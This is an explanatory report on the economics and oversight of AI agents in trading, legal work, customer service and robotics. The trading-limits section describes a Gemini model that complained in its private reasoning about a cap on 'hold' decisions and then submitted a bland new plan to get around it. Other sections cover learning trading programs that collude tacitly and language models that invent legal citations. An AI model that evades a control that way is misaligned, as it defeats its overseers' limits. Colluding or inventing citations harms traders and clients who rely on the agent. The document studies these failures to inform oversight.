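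Nof1 ran a larger contest from late November 2025. Eight models traded contracts tied to American technology shares under four sets of conditions, with $10,000 for each of the 32 combinations. Six of the combinations ended in profit, and the whole portfolio lost about a third of its value, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). The best result came from xAI's Grok 4.20 when it could see its rivals' performance. It made 158 trades in that contest, while Qwen, which had traded infrequently in the first round, made 1,418 under the same instructions. Sina reported in November 2026 that the next season had not begun.

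Barton and colleagues, who work for a company that builds trading agents, recorded trading by a much larger group of agents. For 21 days in early 2026, 3,505 agents using a Qwen model traded their owners' real money in 12 "memecoins", cryptocurrencies whose value rests mostly on their popularity. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, so an agent that bought and sold needed a gain of nearly 5% to break even. In the company's second group, which mostly traded pretend money at live prices, 15% of active agents were in profit over one week, against 53% of comparable human amateurs on the same exchange.

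| Test | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first contest | $60,000, real | 2 of 6 models made a profit |
| Alpha Arena, second contest | $320,000, real | 6 of 32 results were profitable |
| Memecoin agents | Owners' deposits, real | 16.2% of 3,505 accounts made a profit |
| Wang's simulations | Simulated | 0 of 91 runs showed significant skill |

### Separating skill from luck

Wang's test comes closest to measuring skill, because it repeats runs on the same markets many times. Six models traded 56 large American shares through a rising market, a falling one and a crash. They saw each headline only after it was published. Two runs of the same model on the same data, differing only in random starting point, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models in the 2026 market were only 8.7 points apart, so a contest with one run per model is weak evidence of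 which is better.

An agent can also make money simply by owning shares while the market rises. Wang separated this from skill with a standard regression, which splits an agent's daily return above the interest on cash into five parts and random noise:

return = α + b₁·market + b₂·size + b₃·growth + b₄·momentum + noise

The *b* values measure how far the agent's portfolio leans towards the whole market, small companies, growing companies and recent winners. Alpha (α), the usual sign of skill, is the average return not explained by those leanings. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and in the median run the leanings accounted for 78% of the return. The agents' individual choices barely beat randomly picked shares from the same industry. The agents bought the companies with the best news, but two models that Wang tested without headlines earned just as much.

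One system appeared to beat the market. Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside the Trading Loop* that their simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, against 14.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. But the account's largest fall from a peak was also bigger than the fund's. The account also ran on fixed fallback rules, so its success is weak evidence for the language-model analysts the system was designed around.

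Public tests may also miss the best agents. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, predicts that when agents' strategies start to work, outsiders "will not hear about it for a while". Jim Moran, who tracks trading contests, thinks the same agents would do better inside a good hedge fund, with its private research and faster execution. Wang's models were small or mid-sized, but a stronger public model still might not help much, because an edge in trading comes from knowing or doing something others don't, and rivals could use the same model. ThinkAdvisor reports that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in late 2025. That is useful to an analyst, but it makes money only if prices don't already reflect the same forecast.

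### Algorithms that learned to collude

Trading programs can also make money in ways that harm the market. In the 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues simulated speculators with private information about an asset's value. Each speculator used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries actions, records the reward from each, and gradually chooses the most rewarding ones more often. The programs earned profits above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating with each other.

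Two traders can both make more money if each buys fewer shares. Suppose they know that a share is worth $12 more than its price, each share they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price. If each buys four shares, the price rises by $8, leaving a profit of $4 a share, or $16 each. If each buys three, the price rises by $6 and each makes $18. But a trader who buys four while the other buys three makes $20, so competition pushes both back to four unless something discourages them from buying more than three.

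Yang (2025), a discussant of the paper, identifies two possible mechanisms. In the first, a price-trigger strategy, a program trades cautiously until the price suggests that a rival is trading aggressively, then trades aggressively itself for a while, which removes the rival's gain. In the second, a program that happens to lose money when it tries aggressive trading may abandon the tactic and never learn that the loss was bad luck. When several programs do this, they all trade cautiously and profit at the expense of whoever trades against them. Prices also become less informative. In the example, they rise by only $6 of the $12 that the traders know about, instead of $8.

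Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which the Wharton paper says is absent. The other side of the trade loses the same amount either way, though the distinction may matter in court. A better reason for caution is that the result comes from a simplified market with a few learning programs. Language-model agents learn differently, and nobody in the contests looked for this behaviour.

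### Knight Capital and the market access rule

The most famous failure of automated trading, at the American brokerage Knight Capital, did not involve machine learning. Knight's software split customers' orders and sent them to exchanges. In 2005 the firm moved a piece of code, which broke an old function that it left in the program. In late July 2012 it installed new code incorrectly, and on 1 August certain customer orders triggered the broken function. The program no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more.

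According to the SEC (2013), the American securities regulator, the program sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of others it did not own. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. A group of investors saved Knight from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a rival.

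Knight had also broken the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC had adopted in 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to a market to set financial limits in advance and have their systems block orders over those limits before they reach the market. The rule is also meant to protect other traders and the stability of the financial system, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel, so it covers losses that a broker might leave out of its own calculations.

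The SEC found that Knight lacked an adequate check on orders immediately before they left the firm, and that its limits could not stop it from exceeding its overall capital threshold. Comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones would have revealed the problem almost at once. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had already lost. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, interprets the case to mean that brokers also need controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

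The rule applies to orders regardless of what produced them, so a broker that connects a language-model agent to an exchange already needs these limits. Guidance on agents was less developed. By July 2026, FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, had flagged the rise of agents and asked its members for feedback. Almazora reports that banks were giving agents access to internal systems before oversight frameworks were finished. Limits on orders don't cover an agent that writes research or advises a client, because its mistakes reach the market only through a person's decisions.

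### Limits instead of review

Knight's program sent about 1,500 orders a second. Checking them all at one second each would have taken a person over 1,100 hours. Oversight of fast trading therefore consists mostly of automatic limits on what any order, account or firm can do. Language-model agents are slower, but 3,505 of them made about 300,000 trades and other transactions in three weeks.

Barton and colleagues found that limits built into the software worked better than asking agents to be careful. Their second group of agents typically borrowed to five times their stake, whether markets were calm or volatile. The company told agents to work out how far the price could move before they lost their stake. Agents that did so borrowed just as much, and the exchange forcibly closed 5.8% of their positions, against 1.2% for the others. In a comparison using the same trades, automatically closing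 each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain improved the average result by 39 basis points, mostly by preventing the largest losses.

Agents can follow simple numerical instructions. When Wang told one to keep 30% of its money in cash during uncertain markets, its holdings of shares fell by about 30 percentage points in all six comparisons. But even a built-in rule can have loopholes. In a trial before Alpha Arena, Nof1 limited agents to three "hold" decisions in a row. A Gemini model's private reasoning included complaints about the limit. The model then submitted a new trading plan with a bland explanation and went back to holding.

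Limits can also fail for more ordinary reasons. Over two days, a technical error left 24 of 35 new positions in Barton and colleagues' second group without their automatic exits. Limits on each account also do little to stop many agents from making the same trade at once. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the memecoin agents bought the same token within an hour. They all used the same model, but using different models may not solve the problem. In Wang's test, the five models that traded regularly came from several developers, yet all of them favoured the companies with the best news.

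### Which failures make money

Knight's losses revealed its mistake within an hour. Profit and loss also reveals when an agent trades too often, because the fees add up. Small weaknesses take much longer to detect. Suppose an agent trails the market by 2 percentage points a year on average, and that gap typically varies by 10 points from year to year. After *T* years, the uncertainty in the average gap is 10/√*T* points. It would take 100 years for the uncertainty to fall to 1 point, half the size of the gap, which is a common standard for ruling out chance.

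Hidden risk can look like skill for years. For example, a strategy that gains 1% in most months but has a 2% chance each month of losing 60% loses about 0.2% a month on average. Yet it has a 62% chance of going two years without a bad month, which would leave it up 27%. A firm that promotes its most profitable agents would probably then give more money to an agent using this strategy. The records of Barton and colleagues show a similar pattern, with 3.2% of positions accounting for 74% of gross losses. To catch this kind of risk, a firm has to examine an agent's holdings and borrowing as well as its profits.

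Collusion is harder to catch because it makes money for the firm and the losses fall on others, so a firm that sees only its own profits would have little reason to investigate. Limits on order size would not stop it, since the programs in Dou and colleagues' simulations profited by trading less aggressively than they would under competition, and each order would look prudent on its own. An exchange or regulator that sees several firms' orders could look for the pattern.

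## Legal work

A lawyer's mistake can make a client lose a lawsuit or a business, whereas the loss from a bad trade falls on the firm that made it. Courts and regulators therefore hold a named lawyer responsible for legal work, whatever tool produced it. The high hourly fees clients pay for that lawyer's time are a strong reason to automate legal work early, but a lawyer who must answer for the result has good reason to keep doing some of it personally.

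### What legal AI costs and how often it is right

Suppose a dispute involves a million tokens of documents, or about 750,000 words. Claude Fable 5.2 can read them once for $8. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours, costing $30,000 at the litigator's $600 an hour, or $3,000 for a reviewer paid a tenth as much. For the model, writing a 10,000-word contract takes about 13,000 tokens, which cost 53 cents. Searching, reasoning and revising would take many more tokens, but even a hundred times as many would cost less than six minutes of the litigator's time.

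In July 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI put about 200 questions on American law to ChatGPT, three specialist legal AI products and a group of practising lawyers. The lawyers could use any research tool except generative AI. Law firms supplied the questions and model answers, and the graders did not know who had written each response. Accuracy made up half the score, the quality of the sources 40% and presentation 10%. Vals AI's *VLAIR* reports overall scores of 74% to 78% for the four AI products and 69% for the lawyers. On accuracy alone, the specialist products averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT, but they cited better sources.

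The lawyers still did better on four of the ten types of question, particularly where the answer depended on context or judgement. They lost marks for short answers that left out parts of the reference answer, though a busy client might have preferred the shorter version. Most participants did worse on questions involving the laws of more than one state, but there were only 14 of these. Vals AI also reports that the AI products won on three quarters of the questions by an average of 31 points and lost on the rest by an average of 9. Those margins imply an overall lead of about 21 points, which is hard to reconcile with the actual lead of 5 to 9.

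An 80% accuracy score is good for a first draft but poor for anything a lawyer files without reading. Newer models may well do better. But the test allowed no follow-up questions, and it covered research rather than document review or drafting. An earlier Vals study included tasks such as extracting information from documents and marking up contracts, according to LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexander argues in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (2026) that a high score means little if the tasks do not resemble what lawyers do. Alexander works for Thomson Reuters, which sells the legal AI product CoCounsel and has had experienced attorneys review the product's work on 50 complex tasks.

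### Who gains from the saved hours

The buyer's rule compares an agent's cost with a person's pay. When a law firm bills by the hour, the client pays for the person's time, so the client gets the saving from using an agent. The American Bar Association (ABA) confirmed this in Formal Opinion 512, its 2024 guidance on generative AI. Thomson Reuters' *ABA Formal Opinion 512* explains that a lawyer who charges by the hour may bill only for the hours actually worked, however much faster AI makes the job.

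Suppose a task that takes a lawyer ten hours, billed at $600 an hour, takes two hours once an agent writes the first draft. The table shows what the firm earns from those ten hours of a salaried lawyer's time, before paying for the agent.

| How the firm charges | No agent | Agent, eight spare hours unsold | Agent, eight spare hours sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the hour | $6,000 | $1,200 | $6,000 |
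| Fixed fee of $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $10,800 |

Under hourly billing, the firm at best earns the same as before, and it loses $4,800 if it cannot find other work for the lawyer. A busy firm may not mind, but one that is short of work has a strong reason not to use the agent. With a fixed fee, the firm keeps the saving, at least until a competitor offers a lower price. An in-house legal department does not bill by the hour, so it gains directly from any work it no longer sends to an outside firm.

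Hourly billing has one advantage for safety. Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) summarizes guidelines that the New York State Bar Association approved in October 2026 as letting lawyers bill for time spent checking AI's work, but not for time the AI saved. A lawyer who spends two hours checking a draft can charge the client $1,200. Under a fixed fee, those two hours reduce the firm's profit, so fixed fees give firms the strongest incentive to use agents but also a reason to check the agents' work less.

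### What lawyers delegate and what they keep

Research and drafting were the legal tasks that lawyers most visibly gave to AI in 2026. Even large firms used it for court work. Pinsent Masons misled the High Court in London after relying on AI search results, then reported itself to its regulator, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. Lawyers still made the final decisions, signed court papers and argued before judges.

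A new California law, Senate Bill 574, divides the work in much the same way. From January 2027, it will forbid attorneys from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the law firm Holland & Knight interprets this as still allowing AI to help with research, drafting, correspondence and reviewing documents that the two sides exchange before a trial. The attorney remains responsible for the legal judgement behind this work.

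In-house lawyers seem to delegate much less to AI agents than programmers do. At Anthropic, agents write only a small fraction as much text for legal and policy staff as they do for engineers and researchers.

Some law firms also hand over whole cases they would rather not handle. Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts* reported that more than a dozen firms were using Garfield, an outside AI service, to recover debts, and that many of them had no debt practice. Garfield's founder, Philip Young, said that big London firms regarded small debts as an "annoyance".

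### Garfield and claims too small for a lawyer

In May 2025 the SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield as the first law firm there to provide legal services purely through AI. Clients upload invoices and contracts, and the system prepares letters and court papers to recover debts of up to £10,000. Prices started at £2 for a polite reminder, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI law firm sends £2 debt-chaser letters* (2025), and LawFuel's *SRA Approves UK’s First AI-Only Law Firm* gives a price of £50 for filing a claim.

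In just over a year, clients started more than 600 claims and Garfield recovered or settled over £500,000, or roughly £830 per claim. Four hours of a lawyer's time at £250 an hour would cost more than that, so the realistic alternative to the agent is often to write off the debt. Spending £52, excluding court fees, on a reminder and a claim is worthwhile for an £830 debt if the chance of recovering it is above about 6%.

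Garfield has taken over more of a case from start to finish than the AI tools that law firms use on large disputes. This is the opposite of what the selection argument implies, but that argument applies to expensive agents, and Garfield makes sense only because its agent is cheap. At the $200 per human-equivalent hour from the earlier example, four hours of work would cost most of the value of an £830 debt. The buyer can also tolerate a much higher error rate than in a large commercial dispute, because a mistake usually puts at most a few thousand pounds at risk.

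Garfield acts only when the client approves a step, and the SRA does not describe it as autonomous. Client approval is a poor substitute for a lawyer's review, because a client can easily tell whether an invoice is correct but may not notice a weak legal argument. The system cannot suggest case law, where language models are especially likely to invent things. Named solicitors are accountable for everything it produces, and the firm must carry insurance. The SRA also required the firm to have processes for checking quality, with closer oversight during the launch. *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that Young told Legal Futures authorisation took eight months.

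In its first reported court victory, Garfield helped a freelance consultant claim £7,000 in unpaid fees. It prepared the claim, answered the defence and counterclaim, drafted four witness statements and put together the papers for trial. A barrister then argued the case, which depended on the terms of a spoken agreement.

### Invented citations

Language models sometimes hallucinate, citing court cases that do not exist or quoting words that no judge wrote. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with these hallucinations. According to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, it held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, about 60% of them from that year. The quarterly total fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin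 attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered.

The fall may be less steep than it looks. The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October, so it grew by 150 in about six weeks. Only 117 cases belong to the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries must date from earlier, and the recent quarters will probably keep growing as more decisions come in. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database covers only decisions that address the problem, which leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed. The count also cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble.

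The legal data company Vaquill (2026) analysed the 1,492 American cases listed in October. People without a lawyer account for 885 of them, and lawyers for 587. Many people who represent themselves may, like Garfield's clients, be unable to justify a lawyer's fee, but no regulated firm supports them. The lawyers' cases rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by mid-October 2026. Contract disputes were the largest group.

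Specialist products do not remove the risk. Most court decisions do not identify the tool used, but roughly 30 to 40 of the lawyers' cases name one sold to lawyers. Many such products look up documents before they answer, which should make them hallucinate less often. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found these products still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, though the tools tested are now old.

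Courts usually impose modest penalties. Of the 587 cases involving lawyers, 158 led to a payment, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. Vaquill's payment figures include both fines and awards of the other side's legal fees. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 cases. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge in a recent Delaware case imposed $3,000 sanctions on two attorneys but spared a local colleague who had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors.

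Lawyers who hide fake citations tend to receive harsher penalties. A federal appeals court fined one lawyer $2,500 and wrote that a more forthcoming response would probably have reduced the penalty. Another federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Colorado suspended a lawyer who had found the fake citations before a hearing, told nobody and then blamed an intern.

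### The duty to review

Under the ABA's Formal Opinion 512, lawyers' existing duties of competence and honesty to the court apply when they use generative AI. How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task, and managers must set clear policies for their firms. The opinion is guidance, but courts and legislatures have since adopted binding rules.

In January 2026, Colorado became the first American jurisdiction to amend its ethics rules for lawyers specifically to address AI, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026). Under the Colorado Supreme Court's *Rule Change 2026(02)* (2026), relying on technology does not reduce a lawyer's duty to exercise independent judgement. A New York court rule that took effect in June allows lawyers to use AI and does not require them to disclose it. Lawyers must carefully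 review AI-assisted filings and make sure nothing in them is fabricated, according to the New York Unified Court System's *Effective June 1, 2026, the New York State Unified Court System Has* (2026).

California's new law requires an attorney to personally verify every citation in a court filing, and Holland & Knight points out that this includes citations from a colleague or an old brief. If a brief has 30 citations and each takes ten minutes to look up and read, the checking takes five hours and costs $3,000 at $600 an hour, no matter how cheap the model that wrote the brief is.

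Those five hours cost the same as the median penalty, so a lawyer on a fixed fee who cared only about the fine would save money by skipping the check unless a fine was certain. Suspension, a damaged reputation and the loss of a client's case are much stronger reasons to do the check.

Most of these rules assume that a lawyer reads a document before it goes out. If an agent sends emails or files papers on its own, the lawyer may have no chance to read them first. In August 2025, California's Supreme Court asked the state bar to consider guidance for tools that act without prompting, according to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The proposed changes would require lawyers to use professional judgement about everything that goes into an AI system and everything that comes out. The New York State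 Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include a separate guideline for systems authorised to act.

### Errors that nobody is looking for

Opposing lawyers have good reason to look up the cases cited against them, and they can easily check whether a case exists by searching for it. They can also be paid for this work. In October 2026, a New York federal judge ordered an attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. The judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

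A false description of a real case is harder to catch because someone has to read the decision. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees to use AI. The court fined him $2,500.

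No opponent checks contracts in this way. The other side may notice a weak clause and say nothing because the clause favors them, or both sides may miss it until they have a dispute years later. Mistakes in document review can go unnoticed even longer, because the client may never find out that an agent overlooked an email that would have won the case.

Suppose a firm uses an agent to draft 1,000 contracts and 5% of them contain a serious flaw, compared with 2% if lawyers had drafted them. Each flawed contract has a 1% chance a year of ending in a dispute that exposes the flaw and costs the client $2 million. There is a 60% chance that none of the 50 flaws is exposed in the first year, so the agent's record would probably look perfect. Over ten years, the 30 extra flaws would cost clients an average of about $5,700 for each of the 1,000 contracts. If the agent saved clients $5,000 per contract,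 they would be worse off overall, and neither they nor the firm would know it for years. Until disputes exposed the errors, they would also be missing from public records like Charlotin's.

The firm could find out sooner by paying an experienced lawyer to reread a random sample of 100 contracts, which should contain about five of the flaws. At one hour per contract and $600 an hour, the review would cost $60,000, or $60 for every contract the agent drafted.

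## Customer service and physical work, where wages are low

An hour of a litigator's time at $600 costs as much as 30 hours of work by an employee paid $20 an hour. If the high price of machines leads companies to use them for valuable work, it should also keep companies from using them for low-wage work. Customer service and much physical work pay low wages, yet companies automated routine customer questions early and still leave most physical work to people. This is mainly because a language model can answer a simple question for a few cents, while a robot usually costs more than the worker it would replace.

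### Paying for each resolved case

Some vendors of customer service agents charge a fixed amount for each case the agent closes without human help. If the agent fails, the vendor bears the cost of the attempt, and the company pays only for a person to take over. A company that pays by the token pays for both.

Let *w* be the cost of a case handled by a person, *c* the cost of one attempt by an agent, and *p* the share of cases the agent resolves. Trying the agent first and passing unresolved cases to a person costs *c* + (1 − *p*)*w* on average, which saves money if *c* is less than *pw*. If the agent is instead priced at *r* per resolved case, the average cost is *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*, which saves money if *r* is less than *w*, however often the agent fails.

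Suppose a case takes a person ten minutes. An onshore employee who costs $25 an hour handles it for $4.17, and an offshore employee who costs $8 an hour handles it for $1.33. An agent that reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000 costs 20 cents per attempt at the price of Claude Fable 5.2. Trying the agent first saves money if it resolves more than 5% of the onshore employee's cases or 15% of the offshore employee's. If the agent cost $3 per resolved case, it would still be cheaper than the onshore employee but more than twice as expensive as the offshore one.

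Gartner (2026) forecasts that generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolution by 2030, which is more than many offshore employees who serve consumers cost per resolution. The firm expects data centres to become more expensive and AI vendors to seek profits instead of subsidising growth. It also expects companies to give AI more complex cases, which use more tokens and need expensive specialists to set up.

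Tokens cost only 20 cents in the example, and their price has been falling, so most of a $3 bill would have to come from elsewhere. Clark, in *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?*, points to the software that coordinates the agent's work, the systems that look up company documents, and the controls on what the agent may do. Alasdair Miller, in *Gartner's AI Cost Prediction Is Wrong*, blames the way vendors and their customers work together rather than the technology. Miller works for Sabio Group, a customer service technology company, so he has an interest in that conclusion.

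The average cost can also rise while every kind of case gets cheaper. Suppose an agent resolves simple cases for 50 cents and complex ones for $5, and 10% of its cases are complex. The average is 95 cents. If both costs then fall by a fifth but half the cases are complex, the average rises to $2.20. People also take longer over complex cases, so comparing that $2.20 with what an offshore employee costs on simple ones would be misleading. Gartner's forecast therefore gives little reason to think that companies will stop using AI for simple questions.

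### What Klarna automated and what it gave back to people

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched an assistant built with OpenAI in early 2024. According to the company's announcement, in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month*, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 full-time employees. Customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11 and were about as satisfied as with human staff. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%, which is the most informative figure because a short chat can also mean the customer gave up.

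The comparison with 700 employees is harder to interpret. An employee working 160 hours a month would have to close about 20 chats an hour. At 11 minutes a chat, that would mean handling nearly four customers at once, unless many of the assistant's chats were easier than those employees used to handle.

In mid-2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that people would provide VIP service while AI handled the easy questions, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna also tested recruiting support staff from among its customers, who could log in when demand rose. It kept its AI assistant, which Sacra says was doing the work of more than 850 employees by early 2026. Patricia Miller (2026), in *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges*, puts the figure at about 800 employees, with 1.3 million inquiries a month. That is half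 as many inquiries per employee as in the announcement, so the headcounts probably don't all measure the same thing.

By July 2026 Klarna was moving towards having AI handle repetitive, high-volume work and people handle complex or sensitive cases (Wilson 2026, *Klarna's AI Customer Service Roadmap*). The company gave up on replacing its staff completely with AI but kept AI as the first to answer. Its most valuable customers get a person, as Kremer's model would predict if the AI agent is less reliable than a person.

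Other large companies may end up with a similar mix. Gartner (2025) predicts that no Fortune 500 company will have fully eliminated human customer service by 2028. This forecast is cautious, since it would hold even if a company automated 99% of its cases.

### Why routine questions came early

Customer service workers and programmers are the most exposed to AI when researchers count actual use, according to The Decoder. Low wages did not protect customer service workers because answering a routine question takes little computing. "Where is my refund?" may take one account lookup and a short reply, and longer reasoning would not improve the answer.

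Large companies also get many customer questions, so the cost of setting up an agent adds little to each conversation. Suppose it costs $1 million to connect an agent to a company's accounts and write its instructions. At 2.3 million conversations a month, that adds less than 4 cents to each conversation in the first year. A shop with 1,000 conversations a month would pay $83 for each one, so it would do better to rent a standard product.

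A failed attempt also does little harm, because the agent can pass the conversation to a person in seconds, along with a record of what the customer has already said. The customer loses a few minutes and may get annoyed. The person who takes over can be in another country and can cover for many copies of the agent.

Wrong answers cost more when nobody catches them. In the earlier example, the agent saves $1.13 on a case that an offshore employee would otherwise handle. If an uncaught wrong answer costs the company $20, the agent's rate of such errors can be nearly 6 percentage points higher than the employee's before the saving disappears. If it costs $500, the margin is about 0.2 points. A company can therefore let an agent answer questions about delivery dates and send disputed payments to a person.

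A vendor paid per resolved case earns the same amount for a correct answer as for a wrong one the customer accepts. It may also be paid when a customer gives up, depending on how the contract defines a resolution. A buyer who wants good answers therefore has to check for repeat contacts and read a sample of closed cases.

### Robots that can do the work but cost more than people

Physical work is the clearest measured case of machines that can do the work but cost too much. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, which take up 34% of all working hours. Robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. Measured by working time, people are still cheaper for about 99% of the work robots can do.

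The study covers about 19,000 tasks in 900 occupations. It defines a robot as an autonomous physical machine that senses and acts, which includes automated car washes and warehouse arms but excludes surgical systems that a doctor controls remotely (InternetUA, *Роботи вже здатні виконувати три чверті фізичної роботи у США*, 2026). For each task, the researchers asked whether robots could do it only in a space built for them (such as an assembly line), in an orderly shared space (such as a warehouse), or in an unpredictable place (such as a street). About two-thirds of the 34% is work in spaces built for robots (Palihapitiya, *Physical AI*, 2026), so many employers would have to rebuild their premises before using robots.

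*ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (Nakamura, 2026) estimates the annual cost of having robots do as much work as one person, including purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. Suppose a robot costs $200,000 to buy and install and lasts ten years. With $10,000 a year for maintenance and power and $15,000 for part of a supervisor's time, it costs $45,000 a year. A packer who costs $40,000 a year is cheaper if the robot works at the same speed, but if the robot works one and a half times as fast, the same output costs $30,000. A robot can therefore become competitive by working faster, even if its price doesn't fall.

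Packing is one of the few occupations where robots are competitive. Robots can do 97% of its tasks, according to Choi (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, so an employer needs few people to do the rest. Welding is much harder to automate. A robot with a camera can make the weld, but the job also includes moving large parts, climbing ladders and inspecting the result. Automating all of this would cost about five times as much as paying people.

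Small price cuts would change little. Robot costs have fallen by about 3% a year, and Anthropic expects that at that rate, robots would take 40 years to become cheaper than people for 10% of work. The table shows the study's estimates and how long each price cut would take. The last column gives the highest cost ratio a task could have today and still become competitive after the cut.

| Fall in robot costs | Time at 3% a year | Share of work where robots are cheaper | Highest cost ratio today |
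|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | 0.3% | 1 |
| 20% | About 7 years | 0.8% | 1.25 |
| 70% | About 40 years | 10% | 3.3 |

Even if robot costs fell by 70%, people would still be cheaper for about 24 of the 34 percentage points of work that robots can already do. Most of that work therefore costs at least three times as much when robots do it. Welding costs five times as much by robot, and robots would take more than 50 years to become competitive at it if costs kept falling at the past rate.

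These dates depend heavily on the assumptions. Nakamura notes that the calculation keeps wages and job content fixed. If wages rose by 1% a year while robot costs fell by 3%, the gap would close in about 30 years instead of 40. In Anthropic's fastest scenario, costs fall up to four times as quickly and the share reaches 10% around 2040. The researchers also used Claude to rate tasks, abilities and costs, and sometimes inferred what robots can do from similar work. The 0.3% figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but people would still be cheaper for nearly all of this work.

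The estimate also covers only work that people still do. Where a machine was clearly cheaper, many employers switched long ago, so those hours no longer appear in the data. Anthropic found that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell further in jobs more exposed to robots than in others, and that workers in exposed jobs tend to be lower paid. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to treat low pay as lasting protection, since low pay deters automation only while the machine costs more than the worker.

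Surgery, by contrast, is some of the best-paid physical work, and hospitals buy expensive robots for it, as the selection argument would predict. Palihapitiya reports that one company, Intuitive, brought in about $10 billion from surgical robots last year. But a surgeon still controls the robot and has to be paid, so hospitals are buying better or easier surgery rather than saving on surgeons' pay.

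### The cost of an idle robot

A company that pays for an agent by the token pays almost nothing when no customer is waiting. A robot costs nearly as much idle as working, so its cost per hour of work depends on how many hours of work its owner has for it.

Agility Robotics published a cost model for the next version of its humanoid robot, Digit, in a securities filing. Minevich (2026), in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, summarises it as roughly $400,000 over five years, or $80,000 a year. The robot would therefore cost $40 an hour if it worked one shift (2,000 hours a year) and $20 if it worked two. Agility assumes that a warehouse worker costs $30 an hour in total, so the robot is cheaper only if it works more than about 2,700 hours a year. To cost less than a worker at $15 an hour, it would have to work more than 5,300 hours a year, or almost 15 hours every day.

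All this assumes that one robot does as much work as one person. JPMorgan estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one person. If that were true of Agility's next robot, the work a person does in an hour would cost $80 with the robots working one shift and $40 with them working two, both above $30.

Much lower estimates leave out some costs. The consultancy Roland Berger estimates $2 an hour, which covers energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance but not the robot itself. That figure can help an owner decide whether to run an idle robot, but it can't tell a company whether to buy one.

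Failures also cost more in physical work. The robotics company Figure reports that adding video of people to its training data raised the share of household tasks its robot fully finished in unfamiliar homes from 9% to 56%, which still leaves 44% for someone else to finish. An AI customer service agent can pass a difficult case to an employee on another continent, but when a robot drops a plate, someone has to be in the room to deal with it. If an employer must keep a person there anyway, the robot saves little of that person's pay.

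### Fixed costs and partial automation

*Beyond AI Exposure*, a 2024 MIT study by Svanberg, Li and colleagues, had already found a similar gap between ability and cost in computer vision. The 23% figure that Rogelberg cited comes from this study and is the share of wages for vision tasks that was worth automating. Vision tasks involve looking at something and judging it, for example to check products for damage. To automate one, a company often had to pay to train a system on its own images, and few companies employed enough people on a single task to recover that cost.

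In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues developed this idea by allowing for the possibility that companies automate only part of a task. They examined 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations and surveyed 3,778 workers and experts about how accurate each task has to be. Raising accuracy takes more data, more computing or a larger model, and the returns diminish, so the last few percentage points can cost far more than all the rest. A company should stop improving the system when the next gain in accuracy costs more than the labour it saves.

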